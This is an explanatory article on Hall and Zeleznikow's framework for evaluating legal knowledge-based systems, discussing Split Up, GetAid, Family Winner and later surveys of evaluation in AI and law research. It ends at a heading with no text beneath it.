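# Hall and Zeleznikow's framework for evaluating legal knowledge-based systems

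## Why did Hall and Zeleznikow think legal advice software was poorly evaluated?

A legal knowledge-based system is a program that applies stored legal knowledge, such as rules, past cases or argument structures, to a user's facts and gives advice or predicts an outcome. Researchers built many of them in the 1980s and 1990s, for tasks ranging from welfare claims to divorce settlements. They presented much of the work at the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law (ICAIL), which has met every two years since 1987.

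Between 2001 and 2005, Maria Jean Hall, who also published as Jean Hall, and John Zeleznikow argued that the field seldom tested legal advice software properly. Hall took her doctorate on the subject at La Trobe University in Melbourne in 2005, and Zeleznikow had been building legal knowledge-based systems since the early 1990s. They devised the Context, Criteria, Contingency framework to improve evaluation. An evaluator using it describes the setting, chooses from an ordered set of criteria, and follows guidelines that match the choice to the circumstances.

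### Split Up, a system that divides property

Zeleznikow knew the problem from his own work on Split Up, a system he had developed with Andrew Stranieri to advise on how an Australian court would divide a couple's property after divorce. The idea came from a judge of the Family Court in Melbourne, who asked for such a system in November 1991. Zeleznikow and Stranieri describe how it works in *Using soft computing to model discretionary decision-making in the Split Up system*.

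A judge dividing property first decides which assets the court may distribute, known as the common pool, then decides what percentage each spouse should receive, and finally makes an order to match. Split Up uses rules to determine the common pool. The rules came from 51 diagrams that a lawyer with more than twenty years in legal aid drew of her reasoning over thirteen one-hour sessions.

The percentage was harder because Australia's Family Law Act lists the factors a judge must consider but gives no guidance on how much each one counts. Zeleznikow and Stranieri asked experts to arrange 99 relevant factors in a hierarchy. The top factors are the husband's past contributions relative to the wife's, his future needs relative to hers, and the wealth of the marriage. Each of these depends on factors below it, so the task breaks into 35 small inferences. Rules taken from experts handle 14 of them.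 Neural networks, which learn from examples how much weight to give each input, handle the other 21. The training data came from 103 unreported judgments that dealt only with property.

The user answers questions about the marriage and receives a percentage. If the husband has contributed much more than the wife, their future needs are similar and the marriage is of average wealth, Split Up predicts that he will get about 65%. A user who doubts the figure can ask for the reasons, and the program displays the facts it used, the principle that links them to the result (for instance, that past contributions earn a reward) and the section of the Act or the precedent behind that principle. This structure comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of arguments.

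These explanations are independent of the calculation, so the text would be the same whether a rule or a network had produced the 65%. Zeleznikow and Stranieri intended this because they believed that judges also reach decisions in one way and justify them in another. However, this can mislead evaluators, because a persuasive explanation is not evidence that the network weighed the factors well.

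### What it means to evaluate such a system

Verification means checking that a system is built correctly, for example that its rules do not contradict one another. Validation means checking that it is the right system for the task, for example that its answers match those of competent experts. Preece, in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, quotes the software engineer Barry Boehm, who described verification as "building the system right" and validation as "building the right system". Someone verifying Split Up would look for two rules that treat the same asset differently, while someone validating it would check whether a judge would have ordered something near 65%.

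Preece also explains why verification alone is not enough. Verification checks a program against a written specification, and a program can fully meet a specification that is wrong. Specifications for knowledge-based systems are unreliable because users often cannot say what they want and experts often cannot say what they know.

The experimental evidence on this is thin. Researchers at the University of Minnesota planted faults in a 41-rule system for chip manufacturing and tried several ways of finding them. An automatic checker for contradictory and redundant rules did poorly, while people running tests by hand did well. Preece discounts the result somewhat because the checker was of the most basic type, able to compare rules only in pairs, and because the system was small enough to test exhaustively, which industrial systems rarely are.

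Validation also requires somebody to decide what counts as good enough. Whether a rule base is consistent has a definite answer, but the share of test cases that a system gets right is open to interpretation, as Preece points out in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*. Split Up's developers, for example, treated a gap of 5% from the judge's figure as minor and a gap of 20% as a real error, and they admitted that the cut-off was subjective. In practice, they counted how many positions separated the network's answer from the correct one on a scale of possible outputs. The scale for the final percentage had 13 positions. They stopped training once misses of three or more positions fell to 3% of cases. At that point, the final network still missed by two or more positions in 12% of cases.

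Whether a 12% error rate is good depends on how much two judges would differ on the same case, which can't be measured using only one judge's decision per case. Comparing the system's predictions with those of other professionals gives a better indication of its performance. Stranieri, Zeleznikow and colleagues (1999), in *A hybrid rule – neural approach for the automation of legal reasoning*, report that Split Up's predictions compared favourably with those of a group of lawyers.

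All of these figures measure performance, meaning how well a system's outputs score on a test. They don't measure usefulness, meaning whether people do their work better with the system. Prakken (2024) draws this distinction in a conference talk, *What information does an algorithmic legal judgment prediction give?*, and also separates laboratory studies from field studies. Split Up could predict judgments well and still be of little help to a mediator whose clients want to settle. It was intended for judges, court registrars, mediators and lawyers. Stranieri and Zeleznikow (1998), in *Split up*, say that these users' needs differed, so a finding that lawyers benefit would be weak evidence that judges do.

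### Three earlier evaluations

Good evaluations existed before Hall and Zeleznikow made their criticism. The best known is of MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating infections. Prakken, citing Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book on the project, summarises a test in which MYCIN and eight human experts each diagnosed and prescribed for a set of infections. Senior experts then rated the advice, and they rated MYCIN's highest.

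The design suits medicine, which, like law, often lacks a single correct answer, because the raters only had to judge whose advice was better. But this was a laboratory test of performance. Leith (2010) notes in *The rise and fall of the legal expert system* that MYCIN went unused when it moved to the hospital wards.

Tessec, a Dutch system of the 1980s, helped officials decide claims for social assistance. Prakken lists two studies of it, both taken from Svensson (2002), in *The Use of Legal Expert Systems in Administrative Decision Making*. In a laboratory experiment that Nieuwenhuis published in 1989, welfare workers who had the system made better decisions than those who did not. De Bakker and Wassink's 1991 study of actual case files found errors in 34 of 50 files (68%) before Tessec's introduction and in 18 of 50 (36%) afterwards.

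The drop is impressive, and if both batches were random samples, a gap that large would occur by chance well under 1% of the time. But a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the software caused the change. An office may also retrain its staff or tighten supervision when it installs a new system. The later claims may have been simpler, or officials may have taken more care because they knew their work would be checked. To rule out these explanations, the researchers would have needed to compare the results with those of similar offices that did not use Tessec over the same period. A count of faulty files also does not show how serious the faults were or whether any claimant received the wrong amount.

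The laboratory experiment partly fills this gap because it compared supported and unsupported workers directly, though in an artificial setting. Together, the two Tessec studies provide stronger evidence than either does alone.

Dutch municipalities did not adopt Tessec despite the favourable studies, and its development stopped (Svensson, 2002). Very similar programs, the MR-systems, were in wide use by the time Svensson wrote. He attributes the difference to a change in attitudes towards the role of legislation, which has nothing to do with the quality of the software. A careful evaluator in 1991 could have shown that Tessec reduced errors without knowing whether anyone would use it. Adoption does not guarantee good decisions either. After these systems had become common in Dutch offices, de Bruin, Prakken and colleagues (2002), in *The use of legal knowledge-based systems in public administration*,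 investigated how incorrect decisions could still arise in practice.

The third system, CATO, was a tutor that Vincent Aleven and Kevin Ashley built at the University of Pittsburgh to teach law students to argue from precedents, and in particular to distinguish past cases that favour the other side. They reported on its evaluation at ICAIL in 1997. According to Prakken's summary, one group in a legal writing class learned with CATO and another with a human instructor. The instructor graded argument exams that the students wrote before and after, and both groups improved significantly and by the same amount.

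This field test of usefulness had a comparison group, which the Tessec case files lacked. It supports the claim that CATO taught these skills about as well as a person did. It is weaker evidence of how much either kind of teaching achieved, because there was no group that received neither, and some of the improvement could have come from taking a similar exam twice. It also matters whether the instructor knew which students had written which papers.

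### Why law makes evaluation hard

An evaluator needs a standard to score a program against. In law, the obvious choices are an expert's opinion or a court's decision, but both are less reliable than they seem.

Experts disagree, and their disagreement need not be a mistake in a discretionary domain, an area of law in which the decision-maker weighs factors and may reasonably reach different results on the same facts. Zeleznikow and Stranieri observe, for example, that judges dividing property under the Family Law Act reach different conclusions from the same facts because they weigh the factors differently. Suppose Split Up predicts 60% and the judge ordered 70%. The network may be wrong, or another judge might have ordered 60%. An evaluator with only one judgment per case cannot tell which. Giving the same file to several experts would show whether the program's answer falls within their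 range, but experts' time is expensive.

The cases that reach judgment are also an unusual sample of divorces. Zeleznikow and Stranieri estimate that Australia has 100,000 divorces a year, of which 5,000 go to litigation and 1,000 to judgment. A system trained and tested on judgments therefore uses about one divorce in a hundred, probably the more bitter or complicated ones, while most people who might use its advice will settle. The developers recognized this problem and were collecting negotiated cases from twelve family lawyers to find out whether the outcomes differed.

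The law also changes after a system is built. The judgments behind Split Up dated from 1993, when judges had to assess what each spouse had contributed. By 1997 some politicians wanted the Act to presume equal contributions except in unusual circumstances. Such an amendment would have immediately made the system's advice wrong, even though the program had not changed. Less visible shifts in judges' attitudes can have the same effect. Attitudes also vary by place. Most of the training cases came from the Melbourne region, and feedback from users suggested that the system reflected the thinking of Melbourne judges rather than that of their more conservative colleagues elsewhere. Preece lists "Can we keep it right?" among the basic tests of any knowledge-based system. A good validation result for a legal system holds for a particular court at a particular time, so someone has to keep repeating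 the validation.

### The argument of the 2001 paper

Zeleznikow first addressed evaluation at ICAIL in 1999, with his Split Up partner, in Stranieri and Zeleznikow (1999), *The evaluation of legal knowledge based systems*. The same conference, in Oslo, held a panel on why so few legal software systems had succeeded commercially. Two years later, in St Louis, Hall and Zeleznikow (2001) gave a fuller account in *Acknowledging insufficiency in the evaluation of legal knowledge-based systems*. Neither paper is free to read in full. The open record of the 1999 paper contains little more than its title, and open descriptions of the 2001 paper give its main findings without the counts behind them.

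Hall and Zeleznikow began by reviewing published work on evaluating conventional software, then knowledge-based systems in general, then legal ones. They found few reports of evaluation for legal systems, and few for other kinds of knowledge-based systems. Legal researchers therefore shared this weakness with the rest of knowledge-based systems research.

Hall and Zeleznikow then looked for evaluation in the proceedings of their own conference, ICAIL, apparently the first time anyone had done so. They compared the papers of 1995, 1997 and 1999 with those of the first meeting, in 1987, and found little change. This is the most damaging part of their argument, because the field was no longer new. A new field can reasonably spend its first years learning what it can build, but after twelve years one would expect more builders to report whether their systems worked. *The significance of evaluation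 in AI and law* (2013) and Conrad and Zeleznikow's *The Role of Evaluation in AI and Law* (2015) returned to the question in later surveys.

In a survey like this, the share of papers with evaluations may be lower than the share of systems that were tested, because researchers may have tested some systems without publishing the results. ICAIL also attracts theoretical papers, on the logic of legal argument for example, and some of those describe nothing that a user could try.

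MYCIN, Tessec and CATO also show that researchers could evaluate knowledge-based systems well, and sometimes did, so Hall and Zeleznikow's complaint has to be about how common evaluation was and how much it covered. The three examples do little to weaken the claim that good evaluation was uncommon, since MYCIN was not a legal system and CATO came from a Pittsburgh group with an unusually good record of testing its work. Split Up is closer to the norm. The 1997 paper says that judges, registrars, mediators and lawyers had tested the system heavily and were impressed by it, but gives no numbers for those trials and does not describe how they were run.

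Leith had opposed legal expert systems since the 1980s and was one of their harshest critics, but his view of how they were tested was similar to that of a builder of these programs. He writes that very few ever went through meaningful testing. As an example of the prevailing standards, he cites the team behind DENDRAL, a program for chemists, who took users' silence about their problems as partly a sign of success. His article is a personal and combative history that isn't based on a survey, and his belief that working legal systems go unused fits badly with the Dutch MR-systems.

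The three studies give some support to the complaint about breadth. Each answered one question well. MYCIN's evaluators established the quality of its advice but could not have foreseen that it would go unused on hospital wards. The Tessec studies measured errors, but the municipalities still rejected the system. Checks of internal correctness would not have caught either problem, because a program with a perfectly consistent rule base can still give advice that its users distrust, or fail to fit the way an office works.

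Hall and Zeleznikow therefore gathered existing models of evaluation from outside law that covered more than the rules. Along with standard definitions of verification and validation, they presented international standards for software quality, which cover ease of use and maintenance, among other things. They also included Robert O'Keefe and Daniel O'Leary's hierarchy of quality for expert systems and Carnegie Mellon University's Capability Maturity Model, which grades the organisation that develops the software rather than the software itself. They intended the "broad-based" model in the paper's subtitle to bring such concerns together for legal systems. In the framework that followed, verification and validation became one of four groups of criteria, alongside user credibility, technical infrastructure and the system's impact on its environment.

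## How does the framework work, and what happened when it was applied?

Hall and Zeleznikow presented the Context, Criteria, Contingency framework at a business computing conference in Poznań in April 2002, according to the references in *Building Intelligent Legal Decision Support Systems*. That September, Hall, Stranieri and Zeleznikow used it to plan the evaluation of GetAid, a web-based system that advised on who should receive legal aid (*A Strategy for Evaluating Web-Based Discretionary Decision Support Systems*, 2002). The framework was designed for knowledge-based systems of any type, but mainly with legal ones in mind. Openly available accounts give its structure but not the full list of criteria or the wording of the guidelines, so the examples of evidence here are illustrations, not Hall's own.

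### GetAid

Victoria Legal Aid is the public body that funds legal help in the Australian state of Victoria for people who cannot afford it. Zeleznikow (2019) recalls in *Reflections on My Journey in Using Information Technology* that deciding who qualified took up 60% of its operating budget without providing any service to clients. He does not break down the figure, but even a much smaller share would explain the agency's interest in software.

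An applicant for legal aid had to pass a financial test and then a merit test. The financial test compares income and assets with set limits. Legal aid is a discretionary domain because the merit test requires more judgement, on matters such as whether the case has reasonable prospects of success.

The developers built GetAid with WebShell, their general tool for putting legal knowledge on the web. The index terms of the 2002 paper include a decision tree, an argument tree and a relational database. In a decision tree, the user answers one question at a time, and each answer leads either to another question or to a conclusion. This suits steps with a definite answer, such as whether an applicant's income is below the limit. An argument tree resembles the hierarchy of factors in Split Up and suits the merit test, where no single answer is decisive.

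Victoria Legal Aid was introducing online applications at the same time, and Zeleznikow writes that the developers expected its clients to use GetAid from the middle of 2003. Lawyers and officials might plausibly have used it too. Under its more recent rules, the agency assesses merit itself in some cases and leaves the assessment to the applicant's lawyer in others.

### Context

An evaluator using the framework begins by describing two settings, the first being where people will use the system. GetAid's user might be an applicant at home, without a lawyer, typing in facts that nobody has checked. *Using Web-based Legal Decision Support Systems to Improve Access to Justice* (Zeleznikow, 2002) proposed web-based systems for similar people, the growing number of litigants who represent themselves. A grants officer with the documents at hand would need different questions and could tolerate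 more legal language.

This description should also include legal procedures. Victoria Legal Aid's current rules require a case to satisfy the merits test throughout, and funding stops if it no longer does. A tool that gives the right answer on the day of the application may therefore give the wrong one three months later, when new evidence has weakened the case.

The other setting is the evaluation's own, which includes who wants it, what decision depends on it, and how much time, money and access the evaluator has. An agency deciding whether to open a tool to the public needs to know how many eligible people the tool would turn away. A researcher may care more about whether argument trees predict officers' decisions better than simple rules do.

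The evaluator's interests also matter. Stranieri, who wrote the GetAid plan with Hall and Zeleznikow, in 2002 founded JUSTSYS, a company whose systems included GetAid. Zeleznikow had led the research group that developed it. Hall's position was somewhat different, because the Australian Research Council had funded her specifically to study evaluation. Builders are useful evaluators because they know where their system is weak, but they also want it to pass. Writing the plan before seeing the results, as the three did, reduces the risk of bias, though independent testers would reduce it further.

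### The four quadrants of criteria

The criteria form a hierarchy, with four broad groups at the top and more specific criteria beneath them. Hall and Zeleznikow call the groups quadrants.

The first quadrant is verification and validation. To verify GetAid, an evaluator could check that no combination of income and assets produces both an acceptance and a refusal. To validate it, the evaluator could run past applications through the program and compare its answers with officers' decisions.

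User credibility concerns whether the intended users find the system believable and acceptable. An evaluator could watch people use it, interview them afterwards, and count how many abandon the form halfway. Justice Connect (2026), an Australian organisation that provides free legal help, did an evaluation of this type on its online intake tool and found that help-seekers had noticeably more trouble with the income and assets test than with the other steps.

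The rule for the financial test is easy for a computer to apply, but the user has to know what counts as income and what counts as an asset. If applicants enter the wrong figures, the program will give wrong answers even if its rules are perfect. Validating the program on old files would not reveal this problem, because officers have already corrected the figures in them.

High credibility is only good news once validation has shown that the answers deserve it.

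Technical infrastructure covers the hardware, software and networks the system depends on. For a web-based tool in 2002, an evaluator might have measured how long pages took to load over a telephone line and whether the answers reached the agency's records intact. It also matters how easily staff can update the program. In 2003, for example, Split Up's developers revised its tree of arguments to reflect changes in family law, and Zeleznikow says the tree structure confined each change to a small part of the program.

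The last quadrant, impact on the environment, covers how the system affects the organisation and people around it. Relevant evidence includes how long decisions take, how many eligible people get help, and what happens to those the system turns away. Justice Connect found that many people's problems remained unresolved months after they had unsuccessfully sought its help, an outcome that a test of accuracy would not have measured.

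Justice Connect also found that efficiency had improved more in programs that had put more work into their online questions, so that these covered the whole intake process. Those programs may have been better run to begin with, so the comparison doesn't prove that the extra work caused the larger gain. But the difference between programs suggests that an evaluator who studies only one office could easily get a misleading result.

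### An invented example

A hypothetical example shows why one quadrant is not enough. Suppose an agency tests a legal aid tool on 200 past applications, of which officers granted 120 and refused 80. The tool agrees with the officers on 180, or 90%.

| | Tool grants | Tool refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers granted | 104 | 16 | 120 |
| Officers refused | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 108 | 92 | 200 |

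The tool is stricter than the officers, which a report giving only the 90% agreement rate would leave out. In 16 of the 20 disagreements, the tool refused people whom officers had funded, so it would turn away 13% of successful applicants. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The sample includes only 120 successful applicants, so the true rate of such refusals could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%. If the officers were right, an agency that followed the tool would wrongly refuse about 800 people for every 10,000 similar applications.

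Validation reveals this pattern only if the evaluator separates the two types of error. Verification may then reveal the cause, such as a rule that counts the family home as an asset the applicant could sell. It may also reveal nothing, if the rules are consistent but too strict.

Evidence on user credibility would show how people respond to the refusals. An officer whose decisions match the tool's nine times out of ten may stop checking it and so miss the 16 errors. Applicants may accept a refusal from an official website and never submit the form, leaving the agency with no record of them. Tests of the technical infrastructure could show that more applicants drop out because the site doesn't work on their computers. To learn the tool's impact, someone would have to trace the people it turned away and find out whether they reapplied, found help elsewhere or went to court alone.

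Agreement with the officers' decisions is a weak standard, for the same reason as with Split Up's judges, though the example so far has assumed that the officers were right. If two officers who read the same files separately agreed only 90% of the time, a tool that agreed with one of them at the same rate would be doing about as well as anyone could expect. Some of the 180 agreements may also be wrong, since the tool may have reproduced the officers' mistakes.

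Cyrus Tata, a legal scholar who has worked on sentencing support for Scottish judges, has argued that judges respond to a case as a whole rather than adding up separate factors. If legal aid officers work in the same way, a tool that splits each file into factors may lose what made an officer grant aid. Split Up's results suggest that such a tool can still predict well. But when settling disagreements, reviewers should read the complete file, because the tool's list of factors may leave out the reason for the officer's decision.

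### Contingency guidelines

Evaluating everything in all four quadrants would take more resources than most legal projects have. In the invented example, having two officers reread all 200 files, at half an hour a file, would take 200 hours. Rereading only the 20 disagreements would take 20 hours, but it would miss any mistakes that the tool and the officers shared. Adding a random sample of 20 agreements would bring the total to 40 hours and give a rough idea of how common shared mistakes are.

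Hall and Zeleznikow's contingency guidelines address this problem by helping the evaluator select criteria that suit the circumstances described under context. A research prototype with no users might need only verification and a small validation exercise. A tool about to be released to the public needs evidence from the people who will use it, and a tool that has run for years needs a check on whether the law it relies on has changed.

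This flexibility is an advantage over a fixed checklist, which would be either too short for a public service or too long for a doctoral project. It also lets a developer pick criteria that the system will pass. If a developer says that the budget allowed only for verification, an outsider can't easily tell whether this is true. The evaluator should therefore publish the chosen criteria, the omitted criteria and the reasons for the choice before testing begins.

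The guidelines appear to cover only how to select criteria. The abstract of the 2002 paper mentions no method for weighing the results when they conflict, and such conflicts are likely. If assessment really consumes 60% of an agency's operating budget, a tool that cut the cost of assessment by a quarter would free 15% of that budget for helping clients. The agency would have to weigh this gain against the applicants whom the tool turns away but who would otherwise have succeeded.

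The agency could give each criterion a weight and add up the scores, but then a large enough saving could make up for any number of wrongful refusals. It could instead set a limit, for instance that the tool may refuse no more than 5% of the people whom officers would fund, and consider savings only if the tool meets it. A limit seems better for legal aid, because the people harmed by errors are not the ones who benefit from the savings. Either way, this is a public policy decision for the agency, and an evaluation method can do little more than require the agency to make it openly.

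### The 2003 process and Family Winner

*A Process for Evaluating Legal Knowledge-Based Systems* (Hall, Hall and Zeleznikow, 2003), presented at ICAIL in Edinburgh the following year, turned the framework into a procedure. Richard Hall joined as a co-author, and the third part of the framework became "contingency-guidelines". The paper's open record does not list the steps, but the framework implies much of their order. An evaluator has to describe the context before using the guidelines, and use the guidelines before deciding what evidence to collect. A parallel paper by the same three people, *Evaluating Decision Support Systems* (Hall, Hall and Zeleznikow, 2003), extended the process to decision support systems in general.

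The index terms of the ICAIL paper include Victoria Legal Aid and Family Winner, a program that helps divorcing couples negotiate over property, but they do not show what part either played. Victoria Legal Aid may be listed because it was the home of GetAid, because it supplied lawyers to test Family Winner, or for some other reason, since it worked with Zeleznikow's group on several projects. The Australian Research Council's *Linkage Projects* register, for example, lists one starting in 2003 to build a prototype that would help defence lawyers argue about sentences. No openly available source gives results from applying the 2003 process to Family Winner.

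Family Winner would nevertheless be a good test of the framework, because it has a different purpose from Split Up. Zeleznikow explains that each spouse rates the items in the common pool, the ratings must add up to 100, and the program gives each item to whoever rates it higher. Suppose the wife gives the house 60 points, the savings 25 and the car 15, while the husband gives them 40, 35 and 25. She gets the house, and he gets the savings and the car. Each gets items worth 60 points by their own ratings, so both may be pleased.

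Now suppose the house is worth $600,000 and the savings and car together $100,000. The husband has accepted a seventh of the property. A court might have awarded him far more, but he wouldn't learn this from Family Winner, because its developers originally designed it to serve the parties' interests without regard to their legal obligations. An evaluator who only asked the couple whether they liked the result would miss this.

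Comparing the program's output with court judgments, as Split Up's developers did, would reveal the gap but not show that the program had failed, because couples may have good reasons to settle on terms that no judge would order. The important question is whether the husband knew what he was giving up. Zeleznikow similarly points out that negotiators who don't know what they would get if talks failed may accept a deal they should reject. A sensible evaluation of Family Winner would therefore check whether users had that information. Zeleznikow later incorporated principles of justice into a successor, Asset-Divider.

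Hall completed her doctoral thesis in January 2005. *The significance of evaluation in AI and law* lists it in its references as *An Adaptive, Subsumptive Evaluation Framework for Intelligent Legal Systems*. "Adaptive" probably refers to how the guidelines fit the criteria to the circumstances. "Subsumptive" probably means that the framework absorbs existing models of evaluation, such as the software quality standards that Hall and Zeleznikow had gathered in 2001. Both readings are inferences from the earlier papers, because no openly available source gives Hall's own definitions.

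### What became of GetAid

The 2002 paper was a plan for evaluating GetAid, and no open publication reports that anyone carried it out. The public launch did not happen, and according to Zeleznikow, Victoria Legal Aid's clients never used the system. The agency used it in house for five years and then discarded it.

He does not say why. Five years of use suggests that staff found the program worth having, though organisations also keep software because replacing it is inconvenient. We can't tell whether GetAid improved anything without data on how often officers followed its advice, or how their decisions compared with those made without it. It would be unfair to blame the framework for the lack of evidence, since a plan can't produce any until somebody carries it out, but GetAid's history can't count as a success for the framework either.

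The change of users would have altered the evaluation considerably. Before a public launch, evaluators have to find out whether applicants understand the questions. Once only staff use the system, it matters more whether they rely on it too much or ignore it. An evaluator following the framework would have had to describe the context again and choose new criteria.

Victoria Legal Aid returned to the idea of a public tool more than a decade later. Musgrave (2017), in *Legal assistance to be made easier in Vic*, reported that the organisation was launching an online checker with Code for Australia, a civic technology group, to match people with suitable legal services. Code for Australia's team had spent four weeks interviewing people at court, in regional offices and in community legal centres. Interviews at that stage provide evidence of what users will accept while the design is still easy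 to change.

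## Did researchers adopt the framework, and does it fit today's legal AI?

Few researchers appear to have used the framework, though many came to share the complaint behind it. The repository of Victoria University, Melbourne, lists 11 citations of Hall and Zeleznikow's 2001 paper in the academic database Scopus, and 14 of the 2003 paper in which Hall and colleagues set out their procedure. Both counts are low for papers more than twenty years old. The true totals are probably higher because Scopus omits many theses and reports, but researchers can cite a method without applying it.

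The 2001 paper's complaint got more recognition than the framework. For ICAIL's 25th anniversary in 2012, about twenty researchers wrote appreciations of 50 influential papers from the conference, which the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law lists in *ICAIL25*. The list includes the 2001 paper but not the 2003 paper, which explained how to use the framework.

The appreciations appeared in Bench-Capon and colleagues (2012), *A history of AI and Law in 50 papers*. Jack Conrad, who had worked at the legal publisher West, wrote the one on Hall and Zeleznikow. He had come to ICAIL from research on search engines, and was surprised by how many papers never said whether their system worked. In his old field, he wrote, a paper without any evaluation would have been rejected. He urged ICAIL's reviewers to give evaluation much more weight, but did not mention the framework.

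In the same article, Trevor Bench-Capon discusses why ICAIL papers contained so few mathematical proofs. He says speakers addressed lawyers and computer scientists together, so they spent more time explaining why a problem mattered and less on their results. That could also have discouraged detailed evaluation.

### An outside team uses two quadrants

The clearest use of the framework by other researchers is in *An Agile Approach to Validate a Formal Representation of the GDPR* (Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos, 2019). The project had translated some articles of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, into logical formulas so that software could help companies check their compliance. Each formula is an if-then rule stating that, given certain facts, something is obligatory, is permitted, or counts as something else in law. Only lawyers could say whether the formulas captured the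 law correctly, but few lawyers can read them.

Bartolini and colleagues took criteria from the user credibility quadrant and the verification and validation quadrant. Their summary also gives some details missing from other open accounts. User credibility has three branches: satisfaction, utility (whether the system is fit for its purpose) and usability. Usability includes how easily people can understand, learn and operate the system. Verification and validation covers the stored knowledge, including the theory of law behind it, as well as the system's inferences and explanations.

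The team wrote software to turn the formulas into structured English, then improved the wording by hand. Lawyers compared the English with the original article and answered six questions, such as whether the formula included all the important legal concepts and whether its interpretation was correct. *An Evaluation of Methodologies for Legal Formalization* (Novotná and Libal, 2022) reports promising results from four lawyers, two of whom knew the relevant kind of logic, but four people are too few to establish much. The lawyers also never judged the formulas directly, so an error in the translation could have hidden a mistake in a formula or made a correct formula look wrong.

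Leaving out the other two quadrants was reasonable, since the formulas had no users yet and so no effect on any organisation. But the omission means that this application gives little evidence about whether the whole framework works in practice. It is also the only application by an outside team that is easy to find, though others may exist in theses or agencies' internal reports.

Novotná and Libal call the framework "widely adopted", but they name nobody who adopted it, and the citation record does little to support this. Their own review suggests that researchers in this area seldom use any evaluation method. Among recent projects that translate legislation into logic, they knew of only two that people with legal training had evaluated, the GDPR project and Catala, a language for writing legislation as code. Catala's developers showed it to 18 law students and then sorted the students'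 free-text comments themselves as positive, negative or mixed.

### The 2003 workshop

The last day of ICAIL 2003 in Edinburgh included a workshop on evaluation. dblp's bibliographic record, *ICAIL 2003 Workshop*, lists seven papers. Hall, Hall and Zeleznikow proposed a shared repository for evaluations of AI and law systems. Bench-Capon suggested standard sets of examples, Marie-Francine Moens discussed a forum for evaluating legal search systems, and Karl Branting set out an agenda for empirical research.

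Only the titles are openly available, so it is unclear what the repository would have held, and no publicly available source shows that anyone built it. The repository could have made it harder for developers to pick only criteria their own system would pass. If earlier evaluators had deposited their criteria and reasons, an outsider could have seen what similar projects tested and asked why a new one had tested less.

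Standard example sets did become common, though there is no evidence that the workshop caused this. One Chinese collection, CAIL2018, contains more than two million cases. Such sets are easier to share than full evaluations because researchers anywhere can run a program on them and report a score. An evaluation of GetAid, by contrast, would have depended on the staff, applicants and procedures of one agency.

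### Counting evaluations again

In *The significance of evaluation in AI and law* (2013), Conrad and Zeleznikow repeated the 2001 survey on ICAIL papers since 2000. They counted how many papers assessed performance, recorded the type and extent of each assessment, and compared the results with those of 2001. The publicly available record of the paper doesn't give the percentages.

More is known about the 2015 survey, in which Conrad and Zeleznikow examined nearly 140 articles that the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* had published from 2005 to 2014. They used six categories, which Novotná and Libal reproduce:

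- comparison with experts' judgments, known as gold data
- statistical comparison, for instance of how similar the documents in a group are
- manual assessment, in which people inspect the output
- algorithmic assessment of how a system performs
- operational-usability, which covers how a system runs and how easy it is to use
- anything else

Novotná and Libal found that manual assessment accounted for 22%. Bex's *Transdisciplinary research as a way forward in AI & Law*, an essay based on his 2023 ICAIL presidential address, reports that only 7% of articles included an operational-usability evaluation. That is at most about ten articles in ten years.

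Bex also made an informal count of the journal's 2023 articles. At least 30% of those presenting an application had some form of user evaluation or involvement, and a few had tested the application with users in practice. He considers this a significant improvement. It probably is, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2023 figure includes user involvement, which is broader than usability testing, and leaves out theoretical articles, which raises the percentage.

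The surveys give more support to the complaint that evaluation was uncommon than to the framework. Conrad and Zeleznikow mainly wanted to know whether a method worked and how well, so a paper could satisfy them with a good accuracy score on old cases and no information about users. Their usability category overlaps with the framework's user credibility and perhaps its technical infrastructure, but none of their categories covers a system's impact on its environment.

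The surveys are also not independent confirmation, since Zeleznikow co-wrote both and Conrad had already endorsed the 2001 paper. This matters less for a tally than for an opinion, because anyone can count the articles again. Their views could still have influenced borderline decisions about what counts as an evaluation.

### Predicting judgments with the wrong data

Legal judgment prediction, in which a program learns from past cases to forecast how a court will decide a new one, became a popular research topic in the 2010s. In *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Medvedeva and McBride (2023) reviewed 171 papers published between 2014 and August 2023, many of which reported scores above 90%. Only 12 used data suitable for predicting a decision. The reviewers couldn't tell whether another three did, because the data were private. Prakken says that 159 of the 171 papers needed the decision they were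 supposed to predict, but he counts those three, and the review establishes this for only 156.

Most of these programs read the section of a judgment that sets out the facts. The court writes that section after hearing both sides, and it tends to select the facts that matter for its conclusion. Someone who wants to predict the outcome of a case doesn't have this text, because the court hasn't written it yet.

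In Medvedeva's earlier work on the European Court of Human Rights, the best model achieved an F1 score of 0.92 on facts taken from final judgments and 0.64 on facts that the court published soon after receiving the complaint. F1 combines the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds, and a perfect model scores 1. Hints about the outcome in the final judgments may not explain the whole drop, because the earlier texts may also have contained less information. But a user would have only the earlier text, so 0.64 is the relevant score. Across the 12 papers with suitable data, accuracy ranged from 56% to 79%.

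Validation in the narrow sense would not have caught the error, because the programs' answers matched the courts' decisions. Describing the context probably would have, because an evaluator then has to establish who will use the program and what they will know when they use it. Medvedeva and McBride recommend almost exactly this. The similarity shows that the idea is sound, but they do not cite Hall and Zeleznikow, so it is not evidence that the framework influenced them.

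Split Up has a milder form of the same problem. Its training data came from judgments, so inputs such as each spouse's past contributions were the judge's findings. A divorcing couple using the system have to supply their own estimates, and the husband's may differ greatly from the wife's. Medvedeva and McBride advise developers who extract factors from judgments to test the finished system on data that users provide.

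Prakken goes further in a 2024 talk, arguing that research on judgment prediction measures performance, neglects usefulness and hardly ever compares programs with people. He also doubts that even a genuine prediction would help a judge. If a program that got 85% of its test cases right predicts that a plaintiff will win, that doesn't mean this plaintiff has an 85% chance, because the judge knows things about the case that the program ignored. Prakken compares this with estimating whether an Italian woman eats pasta every week. Nearly all Italians do, but that statistic is worthless once you know she is allergic to pasta.

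This argument is strong for judges, who have the whole file and must justify their decisions on legal grounds. It is weaker for a litigant who is deciding whether to settle and has little other information. Prakken accepts that predictions might help litigants if the relevant factors are stable, there is enough data and the system can ask questions. A test set cannot show whether the predictions would improve litigants' decisions, which is a question about usefulness.

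### Scoring language models

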